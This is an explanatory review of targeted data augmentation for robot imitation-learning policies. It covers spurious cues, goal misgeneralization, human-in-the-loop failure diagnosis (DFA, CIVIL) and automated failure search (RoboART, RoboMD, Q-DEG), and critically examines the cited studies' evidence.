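# Targeted data augmentation for robot policies from features people identify as irrelevant

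## Why robot policies depend on irrelevant features

Targeted data augmentation is a way to make a learned robot controller less sensitive to details of a scene that are irrelevant to its task. A person names such a detail, for instance the texture of a table, and software makes copies of the controller's training recordings that vary the texture but keep the recorded actions the same. The controller then trains on these copies. This is needed because of how such controllers learn and because their training data don't fully determine which details matter to the task.

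### Learning from demonstrations

A visuomotor policy is a learned function that maps one or more camera images, often along with the robot's joint readings, to a movement command. The robot applies the function repeatedly to new images until the task ends. In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through the task, perhaps a hundred times, while a computer stores each image with the action the person took at that moment. Each recording is called a demonstration. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes the aim of training as adjusting the policy, usually a neural network, so that running it produces observations and actions as close as possible to those in the demonstrations.

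In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict a person's action from an image. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this training ignores what caused the expert to act, so the network can use any part of the image that helps it predict the action. As a result, a policy with more information can perform worse. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a driving model that sees both the windshield and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This gives a low error on the recordings but fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. A model that cannot see the dashboard has to use the view of the road to predict when to brake.

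Suppose a robot is learning to fetch a mug from demonstrations in which the mug always stands on the same wooden table, though not always in the same spot. The policy could learn to move the gripper to the mug, or to move it to wherever something interrupts the wood grain. Both rules pick out the same place in every training image, so they give the same actions, and even a thousand more recordings of the mug alone on that table would not distinguish them. The mug's position is a task-relevant feature because the correct actions change when it changes, whereas the wood is task-irrelevant. A policy that has learned the second rule depends on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine it.

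Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, work this out for the simplest possible policy, a linear one. The matrix Z contains everything the robot sensed, with one row per recorded moment, and the matrix U contains the person's actions. The policy the person had in mind is a matrix of weights W₀, so that U = ZW₀. If some of the inputs are redundant, there are non-zero matrices V for which ZV = 0. Then Z(W₀ + V) = U as well, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, and training on them cannot distinguish W₀ from the others. A robot that learns W₀ + V still acts correctly as long as new scenes contain the same redundancy. When they don't, ZV is no longer zero, and the robot's actions are off by exactly ZV. Dai and colleagues give the example of a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. They state the result for any non-zero correlation between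 inputs, which is too strong. A non-zero V with ZV = 0 exists only if some inputs are fully redundant or there are fewer recorded moments than input dimensions. This condition is easy to meet with camera images, which contain a great many pixel values.

Looser correlations also cause failures. In an experiment from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion appeared more often with one background colour. Against the white background, which appeared more often with horizontal pulls, the policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top, and the upper book fell. Rebalancing the demonstrations to weaken the link between colour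 and motion raised success to 84%. The experiment covers only one task, but because rebalancing targeted the suspected correlation, the improvement is better evidence that the policy relied on background colour than a drop in performance alone would be.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that pooling data can create such correlations, even in very large datasets. They study Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many groups recorded separately, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. If one laboratory films a mug on wood and another films a spoon on steel, the table is enough to identify the task. Xing and colleagues model two sub-datasets that have no tasks or backgrounds in common, and measure how well background predicts task on a scale from 0 to 1. The value is 4/(C + 4), where C measures variety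 as the sum of the task and background entropies of both sub-datasets, in bits. With one object and one table per laboratory, C is 0 and the table predicts the task perfectly. With four equally common objects and four equally common tables in each, C is 8 and the value drops to one third. More variety within each laboratory lowers the value further, but it stays above zero as long as the laboratories have no tasks or backgrounds in common.

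More varied training data can make a policy worse if an irrelevant feature varies with the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated dataset from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. Similarly, training the mug robot on ten tables would not help much if each object always appeared on its own table.

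### Failing to act, and acting on the wrong cue

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the scenes a policy was trained on and the scenes in which it is used. If the mug robot moves to a kitchen with a steel counter, the images may be so unfamiliar that the policy's outputs no longer produce a reach. The arm may then hover, stall or close its gripper on air, which is a capability failure.

Or suppose the mug stands on the steel, next to a wooden board with a bowl on it. The arm moves to the board, grasps the bowl and brings it over. It carries out each movement correctly, but it fetches the bowl instead of the mug.

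*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this second failure in game-playing agents that learned by trial and error from a reward. In one game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The target was always both yellow and a line in training, so the agent could earn the reward by following either colour or shape. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

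The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) and describes a system whose capabilities carry over to a new setting but whose goal does not. The paper counts as a goal any task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as solving well, whether or not the system internally represents or desires it. The system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, roughly in the sense that a little tuning would get it to do the task. Otherwise the failure is one of capability. Both groups regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous than a capability failure. In the kitchen example, an arm that stalls would disturb less than one that skilfully carries out the wrong task.

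*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured manipulation skill separately from choice in a common type of imitation policy, trained on 100 uncluttered simulated demonstrations of moving an object into a container. In clean scenes, the policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. With three other objects of the target's colour on the table, it picked up the target in only 39.2% of trials, yet after a correct pick it still lifted the object 93.8% of the time and, after a lift, placed it 95.5% of the time. When the decoys were containers of a matching shape, picking success barely dropped, but correct placement fell to 33.9%. The policy could still manipulate objects but often selected the wrong object or container, although some of the missed picks may have been failed grasps.

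Other cases fall in between. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained a policy to grasp whichever of five objects an instruction named, with each object appearing in only three of five regions of the table. When the objects were placed in regions where they had not appeared during training, success fell from 44% to zero, but the arm still grasped something in 31% of trials, down from 57%. In most failures across the study, the arm made smooth, confident-looking grasps at seemingly arbitrary places. The policy kept some skill, but it is hard to name a wrong goal that it was pursuing.

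The policy in that last experiment was a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes a written instruction as part of its input and is built on a model pretrained on large numbers of images and texts. Pretraining has not stopped policies from depending on irrelevant features, although one might reasonably expect such a model to already distinguish a mug from the table under it. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a policy from π0.5, a leading VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its success rate fell from 66.7% to 18.0% when they added distractors, objects that play no part in the task.

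Pretrained policies can also competently perform the wrong task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulated scenes familiar from training and gave them a different, feasible instruction. π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the task it had learned in that scene 60.9% of the time. With no instruction at all, it still completed 51.7% of the standard tasks, so the scene's appearance was often enough to trigger the associated behaviour.

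In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) told OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, *not* to do a given task, and it did the task in 95 of 120 trials. They call competent execution of an excluded task "an embodied instance of goal misgeneralization". The label fits the behaviour, but the test covered one model in one simulated scene. None of the fine-tuning instructions contained a negation, so the result may have more to do with the word "not" than with any visual cue.

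### What augmentation asserts

The direct remedy is to record demonstrations in which the cue varies while the task stays the same. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and the policy tended to follow the camera position and ignore the instruction. When they swapped the pairings, it succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, it succeeded in 75%. For the mug robot, a person would have to carry the mug to other tables and steer the arm through the task again on each, which takes time for every new surface.

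Data augmentation creates the missing recordings artificially. Software takes a stored image of the mug on the wooden table, turns the wood into marble, and pairs the new image with the old action. This assumes that the right movement would have been the same on a marble table. A policy is invariant to the table's material if it acts the same way whatever the table is made of, and training on many edited pairs pushes the policy toward this invariance. In the linear example, the edited rows remove the redundancy in Z. A spurious V no longer gives ZV = 0, so weights that relied on the wood no longer fit the data. Generated images can be useful even if they are not as good as real recordings. When Xing and colleagues left out the third object and instead generated each image as it would look from the other camera position, success on the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 55%.

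The assumption that a feature is irrelevant can also be false. If the owner wants only the blue mug, copies that change the mug's colour but keep the action train the robot to bring any mug. Dai and colleagues object to the colour distortions routinely used in computer vision for this reason: they can confuse a robot whose user cares about colour. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the user wants, which the robot's designer cannot know in advance. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) developed the targeted approach from this point in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*.

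Approaches to augmentation differ in how they choose what to vary. Domain randomization varies many properties at once and at random, usually in a simulator, where the table, lighting and colours are settings. Wood becomes one surface among many and stops being a useful predictor, and nobody has to identify it as the problem beforehand. How well this works depends on whether the variation includes the feature at fault. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained with domain randomization in simple grid worlds could still pursue the wrong goal.

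Untargeted generative augmentation uses an image or video generator to add new backgrounds, surfaces or clutter to real recordings. It typically leaves the pixels showing the robot and the objects it handles unchanged. For example, the mug might appear on marble, in a workshop, or among fruit. The edits can look far more realistic than a simulator's random colours, but they are made without first checking which feature the policy depends on.

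Targeted augmentation begins with that check. Once someone establishes that the policy fails when the wood changes, and a person confirms that the wood should not matter, the copies vary only the table's surface. The editing software may be the same generator as before. This approach needs fewer copies and has less risk of altering something the task depends on, but it relies on the diagnosis. A policy that has stopped relying on the wood may still rely on the light from the window, and copies that vary only the table will not correct that.

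## Finding the irrelevant feature with a person's help

A person who watches a robot fail can see what it did, but not which part of the scene caused the failure. If a robot sent to fetch a mug crashes into the coffee table, the cause could be the mug, the table or the position of either. Running the policy in altered scenes can reveal which of these features affects its behavior, and the person can then say whether that feature should matter.

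In *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, Peng, Ho and colleagues (2022) began by asking people a coarser question about policies that can pursue several goals: whether a failing policy had the wrong goal or couldn't reach the right one. This is close to the distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. Their policy also produced a mask over the image that showed which parts it was using. With the mask, participants identified the kind of failure significantly better than from the actions alone. But a mask that highlights the mug doesn't show whether the mug's shape, colour or material is at fault.

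### From a failed run to a counterfactual

DFA (Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation), the 2023 framework that introduced the targeted approach, works with individual properties. In Peng and colleagues' example, a home robot that saw only ceramic and metal mugs at the factory crashes when told to get its owner's glass mug. The owner watches the failure and then demonstrates the task once in the same scene. This demonstration serves as the standard for success because the robot cannot complete the task there itself.

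Software then edits copies of the starting image in different ways and runs the unchanged policy from each one. It searches for the smallest edit that makes the policy's actions match the owner's. A run from such a copy is a counterfactual demonstration, which shows what the policy would have done if a feature had been different. The search treats the policy as a black box and needs neither the network's weights nor a record of its training scenes.

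To say what "smallest" means, DFA needs a description of the scene. A function Φ turns an image s into a list of entries Φ(s)ᵢⱼ, where i stands for an object, j for one of its properties, and the entry holds the value, for instance "glass". An editor changes some of the entries, and an image generator turns the changed list back into an image s′. In slightly simplified notation, the search looks for the edit that solves this problem:

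minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s′)ᵢⱼ]

subject to |a′ₜ − hₜ| < ε for every time step t

The term 1[…] equals 1 if an entry differs between the two scenes and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the changed properties. In the constraint, a′ₜ is the policy's action at step t in the edited scene, hₜ is the person's action at the same step of the demonstration, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match. This difference is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two actions.

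Suppose the list for the owner's living room covers a mug and a coffee table, each with a material and a colour. The unedited scene has a sum of 0, but it violates the constraint because the policy crashes there. Painting the table white changes one entry, and the policy still crashes. When the software changes the mug from glass to ceramic, the sum is 1 and the arm reaches for the mug much as the owner did, with every action within ε. Changing both the mug's material and the table's colour might also work, but that sum is 2, so the search returns the material alone. If the generator altered nothing else in the image, this is good evidence that the material caused the crash, because it is the only difference between the failed run and the successful one.

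The count ignores how large each change is, so turning the table from brown to beige counts as much as turning it bright red. Changes can also tie, for example if the policy would also have succeeded with a glass mug painted blue, so Peng and colleagues have the user check the proposed explanation. The constraint is also strict because it compares actions step by step. A policy that reaches the mug a moment later than the owner did, or goes around the other side of a vase, may fail to match even though it succeeds. Measures that compare whole trajectories could replace this step-by-step comparison.

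DFA assumes that the designers' list of properties includes at least some of those that affect the policy. If the real cause is missing from the list, as the light from a window might be, the search may find no match, and the user can conclude only that something else went wrong. DFA also assumes that software can read these properties off an image and change them, including by adding or removing objects, and that the designers know which edits are possible. This is easy in a simulator but much harder in a cluttered real kitchen, a limitation that Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They tested DFA only in simulation. MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*, a university news article about the work, mentions trials on real robots as a future step.

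The search is brute force and runs the policy again for every edit it tries. The largest of the three test environments, a simulated tabletop called VIMA, has 29 shapes, 81 colours and up to four objects. Each object allows 108 edits to a single property (28 other shapes and 80 other colours). Four objects allow 432 such edits, and almost 79,000 edits that change two properties at once. Peng and colleagues reduced the work by giving the search privileged information about the ordering of the objects and by checking whether an object's presence mattered before trying out its colours and shapes. They concede that this may not be practical elsewhere, and suggest replacing it with gradient descent or with a model that learns from earlier tasks which changes to try first.

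Once the search has found an edit, the user sees the failed run beside the successful one and decides whether the changed property should matter. If the user wants the robot to fetch mugs of any material, the software copies their one demonstration with each material on the list, keeps the actions the same, and fine-tunes the policy on the copies. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. But a user might consider the glass object a cup and not want it when asking for a mug. The diagnosis would be the same, but the copies would train the robot to fetch it anyway. The user's answer also has to apply to the whole property, so they can't tell the system that blue and green mugs are fine but red ones are not.

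### How well people diagnose failures

Peng and colleagues ran a pilot study of a simpler method, which asks people at the outset which features matter and involves no search. Five people each worked through five randomly chosen VIMA tasks and selected the relevant features from the list. None of them picked the correct set more often than chance would predict.

Two participants selected too many features as relevant. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the two shapes matter, but these users added both colours because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three selected too few. Given "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the goal's colour but not its shape, apparently because they didn't imagine that the goal could be anything but a pan. Selecting too few features is the worse mistake for augmentation. If a user wrongly treats colour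 as relevant, the software makes fewer copies than it could, but if a user leaves out the pan's shape, the software may turn the pan into a bowl, keep the old actions, and so train the robot to put things on anything blue.

The pilot had only five participants and asked them to list every relevant feature of a task, which is more than DFA needs. In the main study, Peng and colleagues asked what had caused one particular failure. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 35, 10% of whom had worked with machine learning, and gave each person 12 tasks: three from each of two simple grid-like worlds and six from VIMA.

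In every task, the policy had failed because the scene had a familiar object with a new property, a new distractor, or a change that was not on the list, such as an object's position.

Participants saw the failed run, with or without a counterfactual demonstration, and named the feature they thought caused the failure. An answer was correct only if it named both the right object and the right property. For changes outside the list, the correct answer was "none". Across 240 responses, people were significantly more accurate with the counterfactual in all three environments (p < .001, chi-squared test). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most features to choose from.

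It is unclear how the comparison worked. Peng and colleagues call the study between-subject, which would mean that one group saw counterfactuals and a separate group did not. Yet they describe a within-subject procedure, in which participants answered questions after seeing the failed run, then answered them again after seeing the counterfactual. A study can use both designs if it keeps them separate. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), for instance, three separate groups receive different kinds of test question, while every participant learns robot policies in both domains. In the DFA study, 20 people answering 12 tasks twice would have given 480 responses, but the study's 240 responses fit one per person per task. Perhaps each person answered each task in only one condition, or perhaps a "response" is a pair of answers.

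If everyone saw the failed run alone first, some of the improvement could come from having a second look, or from taking the new video as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Separate groups would avoid this, but with about ten people in each, differences in ability could affect the result. Under either design, a standard chi-squared test treats all the answers as independent, but answers from the same person are not, so the p-value makes the result look more certain than it is.

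The counterfactual also nearly revealed the answer. The search had already isolated the changed property, so a participant who saw the robot fail with a blue goal and succeed with a red one only had to notice the colour. For changes outside the list there was no valid counterfactual, and its absence may have suggested "none". The finding that people can identify a correct diagnosis from two videos is useful, but the study did not test whether they would notice an incorrect one. The demonstrations behind the counterfactuals came from an oracle that stood in for a perfect user. A real owner's less tidy movements might match the policy's actions less often.

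When the study tested the feedback step, users correctly rejected the proposed invariance 79% of the time in tasks where the instruction made the changed feature relevant, as in "go to the blue object". If the tasks split evenly, there were about 80 such cases, and in about 17 of them the user's answer would have allowed copies that contradict the instruction. One mistaken approval of colour in VIMA could put many wrong colours into the training data. The participants were applying instructions that the experimenters had written. Owners judging their own wishes might do better, or might find that they had never considered whether the feature matters to them.

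Andi Peng, the lead author, told MIT EECS that "humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning". An experiment in *ACTER* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that this holds in general. Sixty people studied crashes by a simulated car on a highway. Half saw which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, and the other half saw only which action to change. When they diagnosed new crashes without explanations, the two groups identified the right action about equally often, in 42.59% and 42.22% of cases, and found a way to prevent the crash in 17.03% and 18.5%. The people who had also seen what the car should have done were nevertheless significantly more confident that they understood its behaviour.

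This doesn't contradict the DFA result, because a DFA user sees a counterfactual for the failure they are diagnosing and doesn't have to apply what they learned to new failures. In addition, the changes in *ACTER* were to sequences of actions, which are harder to understand than a mug's material. The extra confidence is still a concern for DFA, because a confident but mistaken user decides what goes into the training data.

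### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies the opposite error, in which a robot neglects a feature that should matter. Someone carrying a full coffee cup across a table may concentrate on keeping it upright while its distance from a laptop varies. The recordings don't show whether the distance was unimportant or the person was busy with the cup.

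Their method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A person who controls a feature tends to keep it steady, so a large variance suggests that the feature got little attention. What counts as large depends on the feature, so the method compares each variance with those of simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and requests more demonstrations. Unlike DFA, this method doesn't require a failure first.

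Twelve people gave new demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions, in balanced order. They had no guidance, first watched the robot's current attempt, or first read a sentence that named the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues then measured how well the robot's learned objective picked out good movements, as a share of the full range of possible scores. Naming the feature raised this score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot, but those two conditions did not differ significantly.

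Watching the robot didn't help, which fits DFA's premise that people learn little about a cause from behaviour alone. But naming the feature helped only slightly, and part of that gain may come from the learning procedure, which gave extra weight to the named feature only in that condition. The sentence also always named the right feature, so the study, like DFA, doesn't show what people do when the diagnosis is wrong.

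### Marking what matters

People can also indicate what is relevant, so that everything else is treated as irrelevant. In CIVIL, the method that Dai and colleagues built on the linear analysis described earlier, a person sticks small printed tags on the important objects before demonstrating a task. A camera can track each tag's position. The person also talks during the demonstration, for instance saying "pick up the cup". A segmentation model finds the tagged or mentioned objects and draws boxes around them, and the software blacks out everything outside the boxes. It also paints over the tags so that the robot does not learn to rely on them.

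Training has two phases. In the first, a network f compresses the masked images into a short list of numbers, from which the policy predicts the person's actions. Some of these numbers have to reproduce the positions of the tags. The others are free to capture whatever else the actions depend on, such as whether a light is on. In the second phase f stays fixed, and another network c learns to produce the same numbers from the full, unmasked images by minimising

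Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

where x is the robot's joint readings, y the full image and y′ the masked one. When the robot works on its own it uses only c, so it needs no tags, speech or boxes.

Masking keeps a spurious cue out of the first phase, but the cue can return in the second phase. If a bowl stands beside the cup in every full image, c can infer the cup's position from the bowl and still match f perfectly. Dai and colleagues therefore allow for "play data", extra images of new arrangements with tags and descriptions but no demonstrated actions. Like edited copies, these images break the link between bowl and cup, but someone has to move real objects to make them.

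In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block. During the demonstrations, the block was only on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the centre as well, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL also had play data from randomly arranged scenes, which may have included blocks in the centre. Only one of the comparison methods trained on those images, but without the position labels.

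On a real arm, Dai and colleagues planted misleading cues. For example, they always placed a tomato can near the pan when the robot was to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it was to scoop meat. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL did better on all four tasks than both a policy conditioned on language and a policy that used objects a person had scribbled on in the camera image. The scribble-based policy succeeded in less than 15% of trials on every task. This is weak evidence about scribbling as a way to communicate, because the policy had to keep finding the objects while the robot moved, and it often lost them when the gripper touched them. Marking objects on an image can take little effort, since RoboAug, a method for generating new backgrounds, needs an annotation on only one frame.

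Dai and colleagues also had ten people teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each person had five minutes for ordinary demonstrations and five for demonstrations with tags and speech, in balanced order. Participants gave about nine demonstrations each when tagging and talking, compared with eleven otherwise. Policies trained on seven minutes of pooled data succeeded in more than 77% of trials with CIVIL and about 40% with behavioural cloning. Because the researchers pooled the recordings, they compared the methods across nine test scenes and three training runs per method, and the results don't show how much individual teachers differed. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before.

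Some of CIVIL's advantage may come from more precise movement rather than from ignoring clutter. The cup always started in the same place, yet the behavioural cloning policy failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, against 15% for CIVIL. The random clutter could have confused that policy, but Dai and colleagues credit the tags with making the robot more precise at such moments. A tag marks an object as relevant and also gives the robot a measured position to learn from.

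If a DFA user overlooks an irrelevant feature, the policy stays as dependent on it as before, whereas if a CIVIL user forgets a relevant object, it is removed from the masked images and the policy has to learn without it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the robot could remind people during teaching. But a few tags in CIVIL rule out the whole background at once, including things that nobody would have thought to list.

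However, tags and boxes identify objects, and the problem may be a property of the right object. If the owner of the glass mug had taught the robot with a tagged ceramic mug, the ceramic material would have remained visible inside the box, and the policy could still have learned to depend on it.

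## Using vision-language models to find and propose the features

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, could do part of the work that DFA leaves to its designers and its brute-force search. For the mug robot, someone has to list candidate features, such as the table's surface, the window light and the mug's material, and predict which of them will break this policy. Someone also has to write the prompts that tell an image editor what to change, and check that each edited image shows only that change. Doing these four jobs doesn't determine whether the owner wants the robot to ignore a feature.

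Existing systems automate prediction and checking more fully than listing features. In most of them, people choose the kinds of variation, and the software works within those kinds.

### RoboART

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboART, a Google DeepMind system that estimates how much a change in the scene will harm a policy before anyone tests that change on a real robot. "Red teaming" means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail.

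Their robot arm grasped objects on a pink mat. A motion planner had produced more than 3,000 demonstrations with blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit, all under the same lighting. The team trained two diffusion policies, which generate a movement by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One was standard, and the other was a hybrid that could also output a single target position and leave the route to a planner. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under ordinary conditions.

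The researchers chose twelve factors to vary: red, green or blue lighting, a red, green or blue mat, four distractors (a black trash can, a white one, a laptop and a candle), a person close to the table, and a different table height. They also wrote the edit prompts, which were long and repetitive. The trash can prompt, for example, repeated several times that the objects on the mat should stay as they were.

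Imagen 3, an image generator, then made four edited versions of each opening image from held-out episodes. A VLM, Gemini Pro 1.5, compared the four versions with the original and picked the best one that showed the requested change. If none did, the software discarded the image. Gemini received only a shortened instruction, because the full prompt led it to reject many acceptable edits. For table height, the team recoloured the mat and then zoomed in on the table.

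RoboART predicts performance from how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. Before a policy chooses an action, its network turns an image o into a list of numbers φ(o), called an embedding. RoboART compares this list with the embeddings of ordinary training images oᵢ. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is the cosine distance to the nearest one:

s(o) = minᵢ [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))]

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. In the experiments, Majumdar and colleagues averaged the distances to the five nearest training images for the hybrid policy and the ten nearest for the standard one. The anomaly rate of a factor f is the share of its edited images, S_f, that score above a threshold τ:

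α_f = |{o ∈ S_f : s(o) > τ}| / |S_f|

The predicted success rate is 1 − α_f.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set a cut-off that new examples of the same kind will exceed no more often than a chosen rate. RoboART sorts the scores of n unedited, held-out images from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)R⌉, where R is the policy's measured success rate in ordinary conditions and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and a success rate of 0.65, this is the 65th score. If that score is 0.20 and 72 of 100 images with a blue mat score above it, the anomaly rate is 0.72 and the predicted success rate is 28%. If 38 of 100 images with a candle score above it, the predicted success rate is 62%, close to the 65% measured in ordinary conditions.

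The statistical guarantee covers only ordinary scenes, where at most 35% of new images should exceed the threshold in this example. It doesn't imply that the policy fails on those images, or that a 72% anomaly rate means a 72% failure rate. The link between anomalies and failures is a hypothesis, which Majumdar and colleagues tested in more than 500 trials on the real robot, with at least 20 for each factor and policy.

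The Spearman rank correlation between predicted and real rankings (1 means complete agreement, 0 means no relation) was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the standard one. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 and 0.19, respectively. RoboART also correctly predicted a counterintuitive case, in which changing the table height cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

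An average error of 0.10 is about as small as this experiment could measure, because a success rate estimated from 20 trials can easily be off by that much. The evidence for the rankings is weaker. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.7 across twelve independent items has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The twelve items here aren't really independent, since three are coloured lights and three are coloured mats.

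The edits had visible flaws. Coloured lighting left the shadows unchanged, and a new object could look different in the overhead and wrist camera images. But the detector did no better overall on real images of the altered scenes, where the correlations were 0.6 and 0.8 and the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21. Noise may explain part of this, because there were only about 20 real images per factor, compared with 100 edited ones. To the extent that it doesn't, the result suggests that much of the error comes from treating unfamiliarity as failure.

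That assumption is more likely to hold for a robot that stalls in an unfamiliar kitchen than for one that follows the wrong cue. When the mug robot wrongly fetches the bowl from the wooden board, the scene's embedding may be close to those from training, and RoboART would then predict success. The twelve factors didn't include a case like this. RoboART also can't detect the effect of anything the camera doesn't show, such as an object's weight.

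Majumdar and colleagues used the predictions to decide where to collect more data. The hybrid policy was predicted to perform worst with blue lighting, the changed table height and the blue mat. They recorded about 100 new trajectories in each of these conditions, which took about an hour each, and fine-tuned the policy on the old and new data together. Success rates rose two- to sevenfold in these three conditions, and two- to fivefold under the other lighting and background colours, for which they had collected no new data.

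This was new data collection, not augmentation. The robot performed the task again in the altered scenes, recording actions that fit them. This is essential for table height, because a gripper that moves to the old height will miss the object, and edited copies with the old actions would teach the policy to make that mistake. A feature that breaks the policy when changed is therefore not necessarily one that augmentation should vary.

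The large multiples partly reflect low starting points, since a success rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts below about 14%. Majumdar and colleagues compared the fine-tuned policy with the original, but not with one fine-tuned on 300 new trajectories from other conditions. The new data helped, but this comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the worst conditions.

### Following the policy beyond the first image

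RoboART looks only at the start of an episode. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a later Google DeepMind system in which the policy acts inside a video model. An image editor changes the opening image, the policy chooses a movement, and the video model generates what the cameras would record next. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials across eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

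People again chose the variations: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to handle. In simulation, the toys harmed the strongest policy's performance least, the cloth harmed it more, and the unfamiliar object harmed it most. Real trials supported this ranking. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though this is based on only a few conditions. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

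The videos also show how a policy fails. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a more familiar banana instead. The anomaly rate alone would not distinguish this failure from an arm that freezes. The difference matters for targeted augmentation because a wrong but purposeful movement is a clue to what the policy relies on.

### Searching for failures automatically

Testing factors one by one takes many more runs when they can combine. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a second policy to search for conditions in which the robot policy fails. People first choose some variations, such as table colours and light levels, and record whether the robot policy succeeds under each. A network then learns to represent each run as 512 numbers, placing runs with the same outcome close together and runs with different outcomes far apart. The search policy moves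 through the space of these representations and earns a reward when the nearest recorded run is a failure. It learns without further robot runs.

Because the space is continuous, RoboMD can also estimate the risk of variations that nobody tried. In four simulated tasks, its accuracy on 21 unseen variations ranged from 61% to 80%. RoboMD can therefore extend a list of variations, but people still have to start the list.

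Sagar and colleagues also tested whether VLMs could predict failures directly. They used 500 pairs of conditions, each with one where the robot policy succeeded and one where it failed. RoboMD ranked the two correctly 80.7% of the time, averaged over three tasks, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 54.3% for GPT-4o, even with five worked examples for GPT-4o. Random guessing should give about 50%. Newer VLMs may do better than these 2024 models, but RoboMD had learned from many runs of the policy, and the VLMs had little or no such information. Two policies trained on different recordings can fail in different places in the same kitchen, and a picture of the kitchen doesn't show which recordings a policy was trained on.

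Fine-tuning on the failures that RoboMD selected also improved a simulated lifting policy, raising its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8% with 1.3 GB of data. Fine-tuning on a 9.0 GB comparison set reached 85.5%. Sagar and colleagues describe the larger set as "all failures" in one place and as randomly selected failures in another, so it is unclear what RoboMD's selection was compared with.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, search for failures by running the policy itself in a simulator. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that describe object positions, the camera, the light source, and the colours of the table and reflections. It proposes eight scenes at a time and runs the policy four times in each. The search favours scenes in which the policy usually fails but sometimes succeeds. It also favours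 scenes whose embeddings differ from those of scenes already found, because it might otherwise return many versions of the same failure.

A random change can make the instruction false. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the search may move the plate to the other end of the table. Q-DEG then finds the smallest shift in the objects' positions that puts the bowl and plate close together again. This check plays a similar role to RoboART's critic, but it uses explicit rules, which is possible because the simulator stores every object's position.

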